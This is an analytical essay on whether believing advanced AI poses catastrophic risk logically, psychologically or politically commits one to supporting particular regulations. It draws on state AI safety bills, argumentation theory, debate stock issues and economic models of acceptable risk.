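# Does Believing AI Is Dangerous Commit You to Regulating It?

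## The two claims and the ways people combine them

Arguments about AI safety policy usually contain two claims. The first, the risk premise, is that advanced AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe, up to human extinction. The second, the regulatory conclusion, is that government should adopt a particular regime for AI, meaning a specific set of rules with someone to enforce them. People tend to treat the two as one position, so they assume that anyone who fears AI wants a law and that anyone who objects to a bill denies the danger.

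On May 30, 2023, a group of scientists and executives signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement names no policy, so a legislator who agreed with it would still not know whether to license AI models or just pay for more research. It also gives no probability, so one signer may have put the chance of extinction at one in three and another at one in a hundred.

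Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was hardly more specific in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), where he spoke of guardrails, new institutions and global action. The vagueness was probably useful. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many others shared it, and fewer people would have signed a statement that proposed a remedy.

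It did not take long for the signers to end up on different sides. In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, backed California's safety bill SB 1047, and two weeks later OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor to oppose it. In 2026 the companies themselves split, this time over Massachusetts. The state Senate passed a provision that would make leading AI developers undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. As Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported, Anthropic praised it as the country's clearest and strongest AI legislation, while OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of models useful for cyberdefense. Google was also at odds with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From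 Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, whose Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab, had all signed the same sentence in 2023. (The provision may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, found it still stuck in a conference committee in early December, with the session due to end on January 5.)

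Lobbying is weak evidence of what a chief executive believes, since a company has commercial reasons to like or dislike a bill. Still, signing the same document clearly did not determine what any of them would support.

### How much danger, how much regulation

Both claims come in degrees. Versions of the risk premise differ in how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how soon it might come.

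Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, a figure repeated in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. By contrast, the policy analyst Will Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, sides with the economist Tyler Cowen, who grants that existential risk from AI is possible but regards it as one distant possibility among a great many. Rinehart also cites the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa's complaint that people rush to state their "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI disaster, without saying what the disaster is. The complaint seems right, and it matters for policy because two people who both answer "10%" may have quite different events in mind.

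The worst of those events is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Lawmakers have used much lower thresholds. The Massachusetts reviewers would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or to do $1 billion in property damage. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush* (Salib 2025) describes New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature, as concerning disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. So a person could think extinction talk is nonsense and still believe the risks in these bills justify a law.

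People also disagree about timing. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, quotes an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic as saying that the people building superintelligence think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miotti uses "superintelligence" to mean autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. Someone who expects such systems in 2070 will feel less urgency. But Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody knows the date, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to put in place. If he is right, a late date is a weaker reason to wait than it looks, at least if rules written early would still fit the technology when it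 arrives.

The regulatory conclusion also comes in degrees. Most of the disputed regimes apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Mandatory disclosure requires developers to publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Outside testing has an independent evaluator examine the models or check that the company keeps its own promises. Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, and strict liability makes it pay even if it took all reasonable care. Licensing forbids a company to train or release a model until an agency gives permission. Under an international halt, states agree to stop some line of development everywhere.

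People can disagree a good deal even about a single kind of regulation. Illinois, like the Massachusetts Senate, requires outside review, but only once a year and mainly to check whether a lab follows its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who handles state policy for OpenAI, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, while Massachusetts would have the engine taken apart and rebuilt every few months. The comparison is a lobbyist's, but it shows what the dispute is about, which is how deep a review should go and how often it should happen. Even the Massachusetts version stops well short of licensing, because the state could publish the findings but could not use them to halt development.

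Proposals also differ in who would enforce them. Under the RAISE Act as Salib described it, New York's attorney general could sue a developer for $10 million to $30 million. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Some people object more to who enforces a rule than to the rule itself. OpenAI's 2024 letter endorsed the goal of safe frontier models but argued that the federal government should regulate them. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in that state's House, more or less agreed. "The states shouldn't be doing this," he said in SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*. He went ahead with the bill because Congress had not acted.

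### Four combinations

Set the degrees aside for a moment and cross the two claims, and there are four positions. Each has real occupants.

Miotti accepts the danger and wants about the strictest rule available, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence that leaves other AI alone. He contrasts this with the companies' proposal to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the leading labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Altman and Elon Musk quickly co-signed it and Hassabis did so more cautiously. Miotti thinks slowing down would do nothing about extinction. The proposal also had no regulatory regime behind it at that point. In a reply to critics that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable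 and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company was still working out whether and how such ideas could become policy language.

Salib, a legal scholar, is puzzled by writers who agree that near-future AI could kill hundreds, thousands or millions of people but oppose the bills meant to prevent those deaths. His main example is Kevin Frazier, who argued against the RAISE Act. Frazier objected that the penalties might be the wrong size, that the attorney general would be short of resources, that key terms were ambiguous and that there might not be enough auditors. None of these objections concerns whether AI is dangerous. On Salib's account, Frazier still accepts that targeted rules are needed and would like them to be federal. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, accepts a moderate existential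 risk but opposes a pause, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse and that investors, once scared off, might not return. Others, including the economist Alex Tabarrok, doubt that government rules would reduce the danger.

A person can also want rules while thinking the talk of extinction is a distraction. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, called the focus on hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". They worry about biased policing and hiring, and about corporate power. Their fairly ambitious program includes mandatory transparency during AI development, legal standards for how companies use AI, and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones. The scholars who regard AI as a "normal technology" base their own policy agenda on a similar doubt.

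Rinehart doubts that AI is dangerous and opposes regulating it. He thinks SB 1047 was probably unconstitutional, calls bad laws "a real threat" and wants society "pressing the pedal on progress".

| | Wants substantial new rules | Opposes the rules on offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the danger** | Miotti: prohibit superintelligence worldwide | Frazier, as Salib describes him: AI could cause mass deaths, but New York's bill was a bad one |
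| **Doubts the danger** | Schneier and Sanders: compel transparency and build a public alternative | Rinehart: extinction is a remote possibility and bad laws are a nearer one |

The table leaves out a lot. Salib says he is skeptical of AI regulation in general, yet he supported the RAISE Act. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts provision and supported the Illinois law, so its column depends on the bill. People in the same box can also hold their positions for different reasons. Rinehart writes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks, so convincing him that AI is dangerous might not change his view of regulation.

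### Three senses of "separate"

Whether the two claims are separate depends on the sense of "separate", which can be logical, psychological or political. The following sections cover these senses in turn.

The first claim entails the second only if a person who accepts the first and rejects the second contradicts themselves. The table shows that people hold all four combinations, but this does not settle the question, because people can hold contradictory views. Salib thinks Frazier and the others are making a systematic error, but he does not accuse them of contradicting themselves. He argues that imperfections in a bill are a bad reason to reject it when the likely alternative is a worse law or none. That argument depends on a claim about what Congress will do, which does not follow from the risk premise. The danger is still relevant even if it does not entail regulation. A kitchen fire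 does not entail that one should call the fire brigade, since it might be small and an extinguisher might be at hand, but it is a very good reason to consider calling.

The psychological question is whether holding one claim moves people toward the other. Rinehart describes about a dozen meetings with people in the AI safety world who told him similar stories. They had worked on or near the technology, watched it improve, learned about existential risk and now wanted guardrails. Because he was talking to people who already wanted guardrails, their stories are little evidence of how many others learned of the risk and did not come to want them. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, reports the opposite experience. She keeps meeting people who are very worried about over-regulation, while she thinks the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those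 of regulating too little.

People's views on policy could also affect their beliefs about the danger. A person who hates the proposed remedy may come to doubt the problem, which psychologists call solution aversion. In *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, Hadas Gold (2026) quotes the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In his view, the company wanted the rules first and deliberately talked up the danger to get them. An accusation about motives is not evidence about the danger, and this one doesn't apply to Hinton, who has no AI company to protect.

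In the political sense, the claims are separate if a coalition can agree on one without agreeing on the other. The 2023 signers agreed that AI is dangerous without agreeing on how to regulate it. For agreement on rules, Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. They proposed that scholars who worry about AI's present harms and scholars who worry about its long-term ones cooperate on selected policy projects without settling their disagreement.

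Something like this happened in Illinois, where groups with different aims could back the same bill. Didech wanted safeguards against the worst catastrophic risks. Anthropic wanted a baseline for every leading developer, close to what the big labs already did voluntarily. OpenAI wanted other states to pass similar laws, apparently so that it would not face fifty different ones. The agreement was limited, and it broke down over the stricter proposal from Massachusetts. The US Senate has had similar trouble. In September 2026, Ashley Gold reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators negotiating the year's most likely federal AI bill disagreed over how far it should go.

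## The steps missing between danger and regulation

The shortest argument for regulating dangerous AI has one premise, that advanced AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe. The conclusion is that government should adopt regime R, where R might be licensing, mandatory disclosure or anything else.

An argument is valid, in the logician's sense, if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument from "AI is dangerous" to "we should adopt regulation R" is invalid. Suppose R is a law requiring every data center to paint its roof yellow. Nobody would think the law follows from the danger. More sensible regimes have the same problem, because the premise is about AI and contains nothing about any regime. If the danger alone justified a worldwide ban on superintelligence, it would equally justify a crash government program to build a safe one first, and those two policies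 are incompatible.

The British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister* made a joke of this kind of reasoning in 1988: we must do something, this is something, therefore we must do this. People now call it the politician's syllogism. Aristotle has a similar example, in which someone reasons that he should make something good and that a house is something good, and at once makes a house. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, calls this "breathless", since the man acts without considering his options or the cost. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, makes the point about AI directly: noticing that AI companies put the world at risk is not enough to support more government involvement. (He is not the economist Alex Tabarrok, who has similar doubts.)

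Getting from the danger to a regime takes five bridging premises. With them, the argument looks like this:

1. Advanced AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe (the risk premise).
2. Lowering that chance is worth what people would give up for it (stakes).
3. Regime R would lower it (effectiveness).
4. R would not create as much danger as it removes (side effects).
5. No other option would do better, including leaving things as they are (alternatives).
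6. The body that would impose R has the right to impose it (authority).
7. Therefore, that body should adopt R.

Strictly, the argument needs one more premise, that a government should do the best thing it has the right to do, but few people in AI policy would dispute that. The premises also overlap. If "do better" in line 5 covers every cost and benefit, it already includes stakes, effectiveness and side effects. Separating them still helps, because people reject them for different reasons and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another.

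### Accepting the danger and rejecting the regime

A person who denies the stakes premise accepts that the danger is real but thinks the risk is worth taking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary death from aging and disease, which superintelligence might prevent. He takes a "person-affecting" stance, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Somebody who also cares about future generations will probably get a different answer from the same odds, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, while a delay of some years would not. In the online discussion of the paper,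 Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

Matthew Barnett made a more personal version of the argument in the comments under Tabarrok's essay. He puts the probability of doom at not much more than 10%, and he worries that delaying AI through regulation would take years off the lives of his family and friends. About 0.7% of people died in a normal year before the pandemic, so he thinks a one-year pause would have to cut the risk by more than that to be worthwhile. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is far more worried, agreed that this was about the right threshold for people who mostly care about those now alive,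 but thought a pause would easily exceed it. He expected a pause right around the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work) to improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points. Barnett found it plausible that a pause could meet the threshold but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer, so a disagreement that began over the stakes became one about whether a pause would work.

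Someone who denies the effectiveness premise can still want the danger removed as much as anyone. Tabarrok's main argument denies that premise while assuming the danger is real. He expects governments to neglect the risk of an existential catastrophe because nearly all the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after current officials had left office. He also expects them to keep racing to put AI into their armed forces, whatever they require of private companies. His position is coherent even if he is wrong about governments, but it has to be argued separately for each form of regulation, because a government too short-sighted to run a good licensing agency might still manage to make companies publish their test results.

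A regulatory regime can also work and still be a bad idea. In *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, Macagno and Walton (2018) borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of blowing up a house to kill a fly. This would work, and we object only because of what else it would do. We should put up with the fly if there were no other way to get rid of it.

In AI policy, the harm people fear from regulation is usually a loss of political freedom. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Kokotajlo, wrote about the rules that would satisfy people who think doom is more than 80% likely. He thinks these rules have a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe themselves, either by bringing about totalitarianism or because governments turn out to be worse than companies at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He did not know how high the chance was. *AI Pause Will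 Likely Backfire* lists more technical side effects. A pause could force safety researchers to test their ideas on weak models, and it could drive research underground or to countries with looser rules. It could also make later progress more sudden, which would concentrate power in a few systems. The essay also argues for optimism about alignment, so it is only partly an example of accepting the danger but rejecting the remedy.

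Fear of totalitarianism can also be a reason to support regulation. Wei Dai, who has arguably lived under totalitarianism and whose parents certainly did, supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI makes it more likely.

Most people who deny the alternatives premise want some other rule. Kokotajlo wrote that if he had a megaphone, he would not use it to call for more AI regulation in general, because he wants particular rules that he thinks would work. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. They would also have to publish the goals and constraints their AIs are supposed to have, and their reasons for believing the AIs have them. His most ambitious proposal is to move all AGI research into one United Nations project, where member nations would vote on each major training run. He would also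 welcome a pause, but he thinks some of the other options are better and more likely to happen, though easier for companies to corrupt.

If a regime is the only thing that would work, then, as Macagno and Walton explain, one has to ask whether adopting it is better than living with the problem. If several things would work, the problem alone cannot justify picking one of them. So it matters that Miotti thinks a slowdown would do nothing to prevent extinction, because if a slowdown would also prevent it, the danger would no longer favor a ban in particular.

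Finally, a person can agree that a regulatory regime would work well but deny that the body proposing it has the moral authority to impose it. A strict libertarian might say this of any government. One of Tabarrok's commenters, cSkeleton, takes nearly the opposite view, that elected governments have the most moral authority to act for everyone, and that ideally a diverse group of nations would act together. Even on that view, it is somewhat awkward for one US state to set terms for a technology that the whole world uses. The body may also lack legal authority. If Rinehart was right that SB 1047 was unconstitutional, a court could have struck it down however dangerous AI is.

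Objections to a government's authority to regulate are easy to confuse with claims that an alternative would be better. When Didech said that the states shouldn't be regulating AI, he may have meant that they had no right to, or only that Congress would do it better. He sponsored the Illinois law anyway, which fits the second reading more easily.

### Facts, attitudes and stock issues

The short argument fails partly because it moves from a claim about what is the case, that AI is dangerous, to a claim about what ought to be done, that AI should be regulated. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complained that writers on morality make this kind of move without explaining it. The argument needs at least one further premise about values.

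But Hume's gap is fairly easy to fill here, since almost everybody agrees that human extinction would be terrible and that governments ought to prevent terrible things when they can. Even with both claims added, the short argument is still invalid, because they leave open whether R would prevent anything. Most of what is missing is missing because the risk premise is about AI, while effectiveness and side effects are about the regime.

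The twentieth-century philosopher C. L. Stevenson offers a more useful tool, a distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, and in attitude when their desires or plans can't all be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example, in which John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous, and John agrees that it is but wants to play anyway. If he has already taken injury statistics into account, citing more of them won't settle the argument.

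Someone who accepts Bostrom's person-affecting reasoning is in roughly John's position. Barnett and Kokotajlo, by contrast, mainly disagreed in belief once they had settled on the 0.7% bar, and better evidence about pauses could in principle have led them to agree. Most real disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's example of a wage dispute, the union wants higher pay and the company doesn't, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and whether the company could afford a raise.

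According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Stevenson thought that attitudes determine which disputed beliefs are relevant. For instance, how many lives a delay would cost matters a great deal to Barnett and much less to someone who thinks mainly about future generations. Stevenson also noticed that a dispute can end while the facts remain unsettled, if both sides come to want the same thing. The Illinois law got its support in about this way. (Stevenson went further and held that moral judgments themselves consist at least partly of attitudes. One can use his distinction without accepting that.)

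Philosophers who study argument use a checklist of critical questions to test reasoning from a goal to an action. Macagno and Walton's version has five. Are there other means to the goal? Is this one acceptable, or the best? Can the agent do it? Does it have bad side effects? Does the agent have other goals that conflict with it? These cover most of the bridging premises. The question about conflicting goals corresponds to stakes, and the reasoning already includes effectiveness, since it claims that the action is a means to the goal. Authority has no obvious counterpart, probably because the basic case is a person deciding what to do for himself, such as how to heat his hut, which doesn't require anyone's permission. The question of authority does arise when a government wants to license AI models, because it is making decisions for other people.

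Whether the agent can carry out a proposed action deserves more attention than it gets in AI policy. Kokotajlo doubts that a pause will happen because he thinks the corporations are too powerful. That might be a reason to spend time campaigning for something else, but it doesn't show that a pause would be a bad rule.

American high school debaters learn a similar list, known as the stock issues. Smelko and Smelko (2013), in *Debate 101*, name five of them:

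- topicality, which is whether the plan falls under the motion
- significance, also called harms, which is whether there is a serious problem
- inherency, which is whether the present system is failing to solve it and why
- solvency, which is whether the plan would solve it
- disadvantages, which is whether the plan would cause new problems

San José State University's student handout *Stock Issues of Policy* has blunter names for the last four: ill, blame, cure and cost. The risk premise is a claim about only the first of these, the ill.

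Inherency is the step that people arguing about AI most often skip. To establish it, a debater has to show that the present system would fail even with minor modifications. For AI, that means asking what existing liability law and the companies' voluntary practices already do. If the big labs already did most of what the Illinois law requires, as Anthropic suggested, then the law's main benefit for those labs is to keep them from dropping those practices, which could still be a large benefit.

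### When the danger is refuted

People also make the opposite mistake, which logicians call denying the antecedent. Suppose someone argues that if AI might wipe out humanity, government should make developers publish their safety plans, and a critic then shows that AI will not wipe out humanity. It doesn't follow that government shouldn't require the plans. They might still help prevent an accident that kills fifty people, and Schneier and Sanders want mandatory transparency for reasons unrelated to extinction.

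If the extinction argument fails, how much support a regime loses depends on what other justifications it has. Miotti's ban would lose most of its support, since it targets only the systems he expects to be uncontrollable. A disclosure rule would lose much less. An expensive regime with two justifications might need both to be worth its cost, so refuting the extinction argument could defeat it even though the other justification is good.

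A bad bill is also not evidence that AI is safe. Even if Tabarrok were right about every government, AI would be just as dangerous. If anything, his readers should then be more worried, because there would be one fewer possible remedy.

### Whether the danger creates a duty to propose something

So far the two claims look quite independent. The best objection is that nobody can believe in a grave danger and treat it as irrelevant to what to do. Someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone has a very strong reason to want something done. If they then reject licensing, disclosure, liability, a pause and every other proposal, it seems fair to ask what they would do instead.

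Kokotajlo put this to Tabarrok: "What do you think will happen, if there is no regulation of AGI?" He granted that regulation often goes badly. But so does surgery, he wrote, and we still operate on patients who will probably die without it. (Bostrom uses surgery to make almost the reverse point. For him the operation is building superintelligence, and for Kokotajlo it is regulating it.)

Kokotajlo is right that leaving things alone is also a choice with consequences. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts governments for their short terms of office would entrust existential risk to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms are better at taking the future into account. A retiring farmer doesn't ruin his soil in his last season, because that would lower the farm's price, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such asset to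 sell.

This answer has some force, but it applies only weakly to extinction. The farmer looks after the soil because a future buyer will pay for it. After an extinction there are no buyers, and even before one, a company's share price will not reflect most of the harm the company might do to outsiders. Tabarrok concedes that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

On the standard account in argumentation theory, which Godden and Walton (2007) describe, a successful argument of a familiar type creates a presumption in favor of its conclusion and shifts the burden of proof to whoever objects. But the type of argument relevant here needs both a goal and a means of achieving it to support an action. Someone who has shown only that AI is dangerous has supplied the goal but not the means, so there is no presumption yet in favor of any regulatory regime.

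Competitive debate has a similar rule. Smelko and Smelko put the burden of proof on the side that wants a change, as a court puts it on the prosecutor. To make a complete case, that side must show that there is a harm, that the present system fails to address it, and that its plan would work. The opposing team can offer a counterplan, but it can instead argue only that the plan wouldn't solve the problem.

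A debate round ends when the judge votes, but the danger from AI would still be there afterward, so an objector outside a tournament should also say what to do about it. Kokotajlo would propose a different set of rules. Someone else might prefer to fund safety research, or to wait for a specific warning sign and prepare a law in the meantime. A person persuaded by the surgery comparison might say that we should go ahead and accept the risk. One could even hold that every remedy so far would make things worse, and that we have to live with the danger until somebody thinks of a better one. That last answer is uncomfortable when the danger might kill everyone, and the graver the danger, the stronger the evidence for that answer should be. Minor flaws in a bill, such as a penalty that is slightly the wrong size, would not be enough.

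A person can't reasonably claim to believe AI is dangerous, reject each proposal and show no interest in what would work. This isn't strictly a contradiction, but it suggests that they don't really believe in the danger or haven't thought about it much.

The duty to propose something is weaker than a duty to support whatever has been proposed. Seth Herd, who does not share this view, reported that many on the forum LessWrong think the situation is so desperate that it would make sense to gamble on any change. That might be reasonable for someone who is nearly certain of doom, since a random change could hardly make things worse. For someone who puts doom at 10%, it is a terrible idea, because a random change could spoil the 90% chance of a good future. Ngo quoted a related warning from the researcher Scott Garrabrant that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything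 up, because their best hope is that they are mistaken.

Advocates of a regulatory regime also need to explain their reasoning. Ngo complained that he had seen them write very little about how regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, might increase the risk from AI. The commenter Orpheus16 replied that nearly everyone he regularly talks to in AI policy had thought about it, at least enough to name the obvious ways it could happen. Ngo said he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts. The complaint surprised Kokotajlo, who remembered telling Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome and that this made him seriously question whether their work was helping.

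## Weighing a regime's benefits against its costs

Most of the bridging premises fit into one inequality. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of size L. A regime prevents some of the expected loss, may add some of its own, and has ordinary costs such as compliance and delay. Dividing everything by L gives the condition for supporting the regime:

p·e − q > c

- p is the probability of catastrophe without the regime.
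- e is the fraction of that probability the regime removes, so e = 0.2 turns a 10% risk into an 8% one.
- q is the probability of catastrophe that the regime itself adds, for instance by pushing research into careless countries.
- c is the regime's ordinary cost as a fraction of the loss. If the catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as everything people give up for the regime, c is 0.5%.

The risk premise is a claim about p, the effectiveness premise is about e, and the side-effects premise is mostly about q. Someone who denies the stakes premise thinks c is too high. Barnett's argument about a one-year pause was the same calculation with q = 0 and c = 0.7%, and Kokotajlo replied that p·e would be at least 10%.

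The model assumes one kind of catastrophe, of one size, and uses a single number for each estimate. It doesn't include authority. It compares a regime only with doing nothing, so choosing among several regimes requires calculating p·e − q − c for each and taking the largest. A regime's ordinary benefits, such as less fraud, reduce c and could make it negative. The model also treats a 1% chance of a loss as one hundredth as bad as the loss, which people who favor precaution dispute.

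### Four people and two rules

Ana and Ben are arguing about a licensing law. They agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and that the law would cost 0.5% of what a catastrophe would. Ana thinks licensing would remove a fifth of that risk and add half a percentage point of new risk. Ben thinks it would remove a twentieth and add a full point.

Carla and Dan are discussing a cheap reporting rule that adds no risk and costs 0.05% of the loss. Carla puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, and Dan puts it at 20%, forty times higher. But Carla expects any catastrophe to come from a sloppy company, so she thinks reporting would prevent half of the risk. Dan is worried about superintelligence that nobody can control, and he thinks reports would prevent only a fiftieth. (All these numbers are invented.)

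| | p | e | q | c | p·e − q | Verdict | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | Supports | 5% |
| Ben | 10% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5% | Opposes | 30% |
| Carla | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.25% | Supports | 0.1% |
| Dan | 20% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.4% | Supports | 2.5% |

Ana and Ben disagree about the law even though they agree completely about the danger, while Carla and Dan have very different views of the danger but agree about the rule.

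The last column gives each person's break-even point for p, the value at which the regime's expected benefit equals its cost. Rearranging the inequality gives p = (c + q)/e, which for Ben is 1.5% divided by 0.05, or 30%. So if Ben raised his estimate from 10% to 25%, he would still oppose licensing. At his current estimate, he would support it if he came to think that it removes more than 0.15 of the risk. Changing only his view of the added risk or the law's cost would not be enough. If he decided that licensing added no risk, its expected benefit, p·e, would only equal its remaining cost of 0.5%. If the law were free, he would still think it did more harm than good because of the risk it adds.

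Carla and Dan both support the rule, but a change in one estimate could end their agreement. If Dan accepted Carla's estimate of 0.5% but still thought reports were nearly useless, his p·e would fall to 0.01% and he would oppose the rule. Carla could cut her estimate by more than half and still support it.

### How much risk growth is worth

People can agree on p, e and q and still disagree about c, because they put different values on what would be lost under the regime. If AI would make everyone much richer, the main cost of stopping it is the lost growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk that growth would justify.

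In his simplest model, society decides how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up".) Society should continue until another year's risk costs as much as another year's growth is worth, which happens when

v = g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The usual estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. With these numbers g/δ is 10. As people get richer, v rises because their lives become more valuable relative to extra money, and the AI should run until v reaches 10.

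How long v takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Economists measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to the well-being money can buy, and doubling today's consumption gets people halfway to it. In that case v reaches 10 after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%, even though the AI is just as dangerous as in the first case.

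The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk, at least when γ is 1. If that risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is less than v's current value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on.

In a richer version of the model, the risk comes only once, at launch, and the alternative to AI is ordinary growth of 2% a year. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking under several assumptions about the AI's benefits.

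| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

On Jones's numbers, unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7% when γ is 2, because it would raise the value of a year of present American life only from 6 units of well-being to 7. Somebody whose income would otherwise never change should accept a one-in-seven risk for that gain. Ordinary growth would deliver about half of the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is about half as large.

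Longer lives make much more difference than money. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years in the model, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. If the danger is 10% and γ is 2, a permanent halt to AI that works perfectly and adds no risk is a good idea if AI would only make people rich, but not if it would also halve the death rate.

In Jones's model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. With γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

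I would be wary of reading any of these percentages as advice to a government, and Jones doesn't offer them as that.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of humanity, though many people think the chance of extinction is worse. In *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden (2024) extended the simple model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. After he corrected a coding error in 2025, the results supported a pause for some settings.

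### How much to spend

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much making it safer is worth. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

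Spending that much makes sense only if it reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the calculation also counts one future generation, the same size as the present one, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP.

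Jones also finds that it is best to spend nothing if the value of the lives that spending could save, multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending, is less than 1 in his units. The baseline value of this product is 3, so the best amount would fall to zero if the spending were one-fifth as effective or if the extinction risk were 0.1%. When he ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

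The weak point is effectiveness, e in the inequality. The paper has little evidence about it, since nobody has tried spending a year's GDP on AI safety. The paper is also about spending, which need not involve regulation. Jones ends by asking what policies would be appropriate and suggests a tax on AI chips as one possibility.

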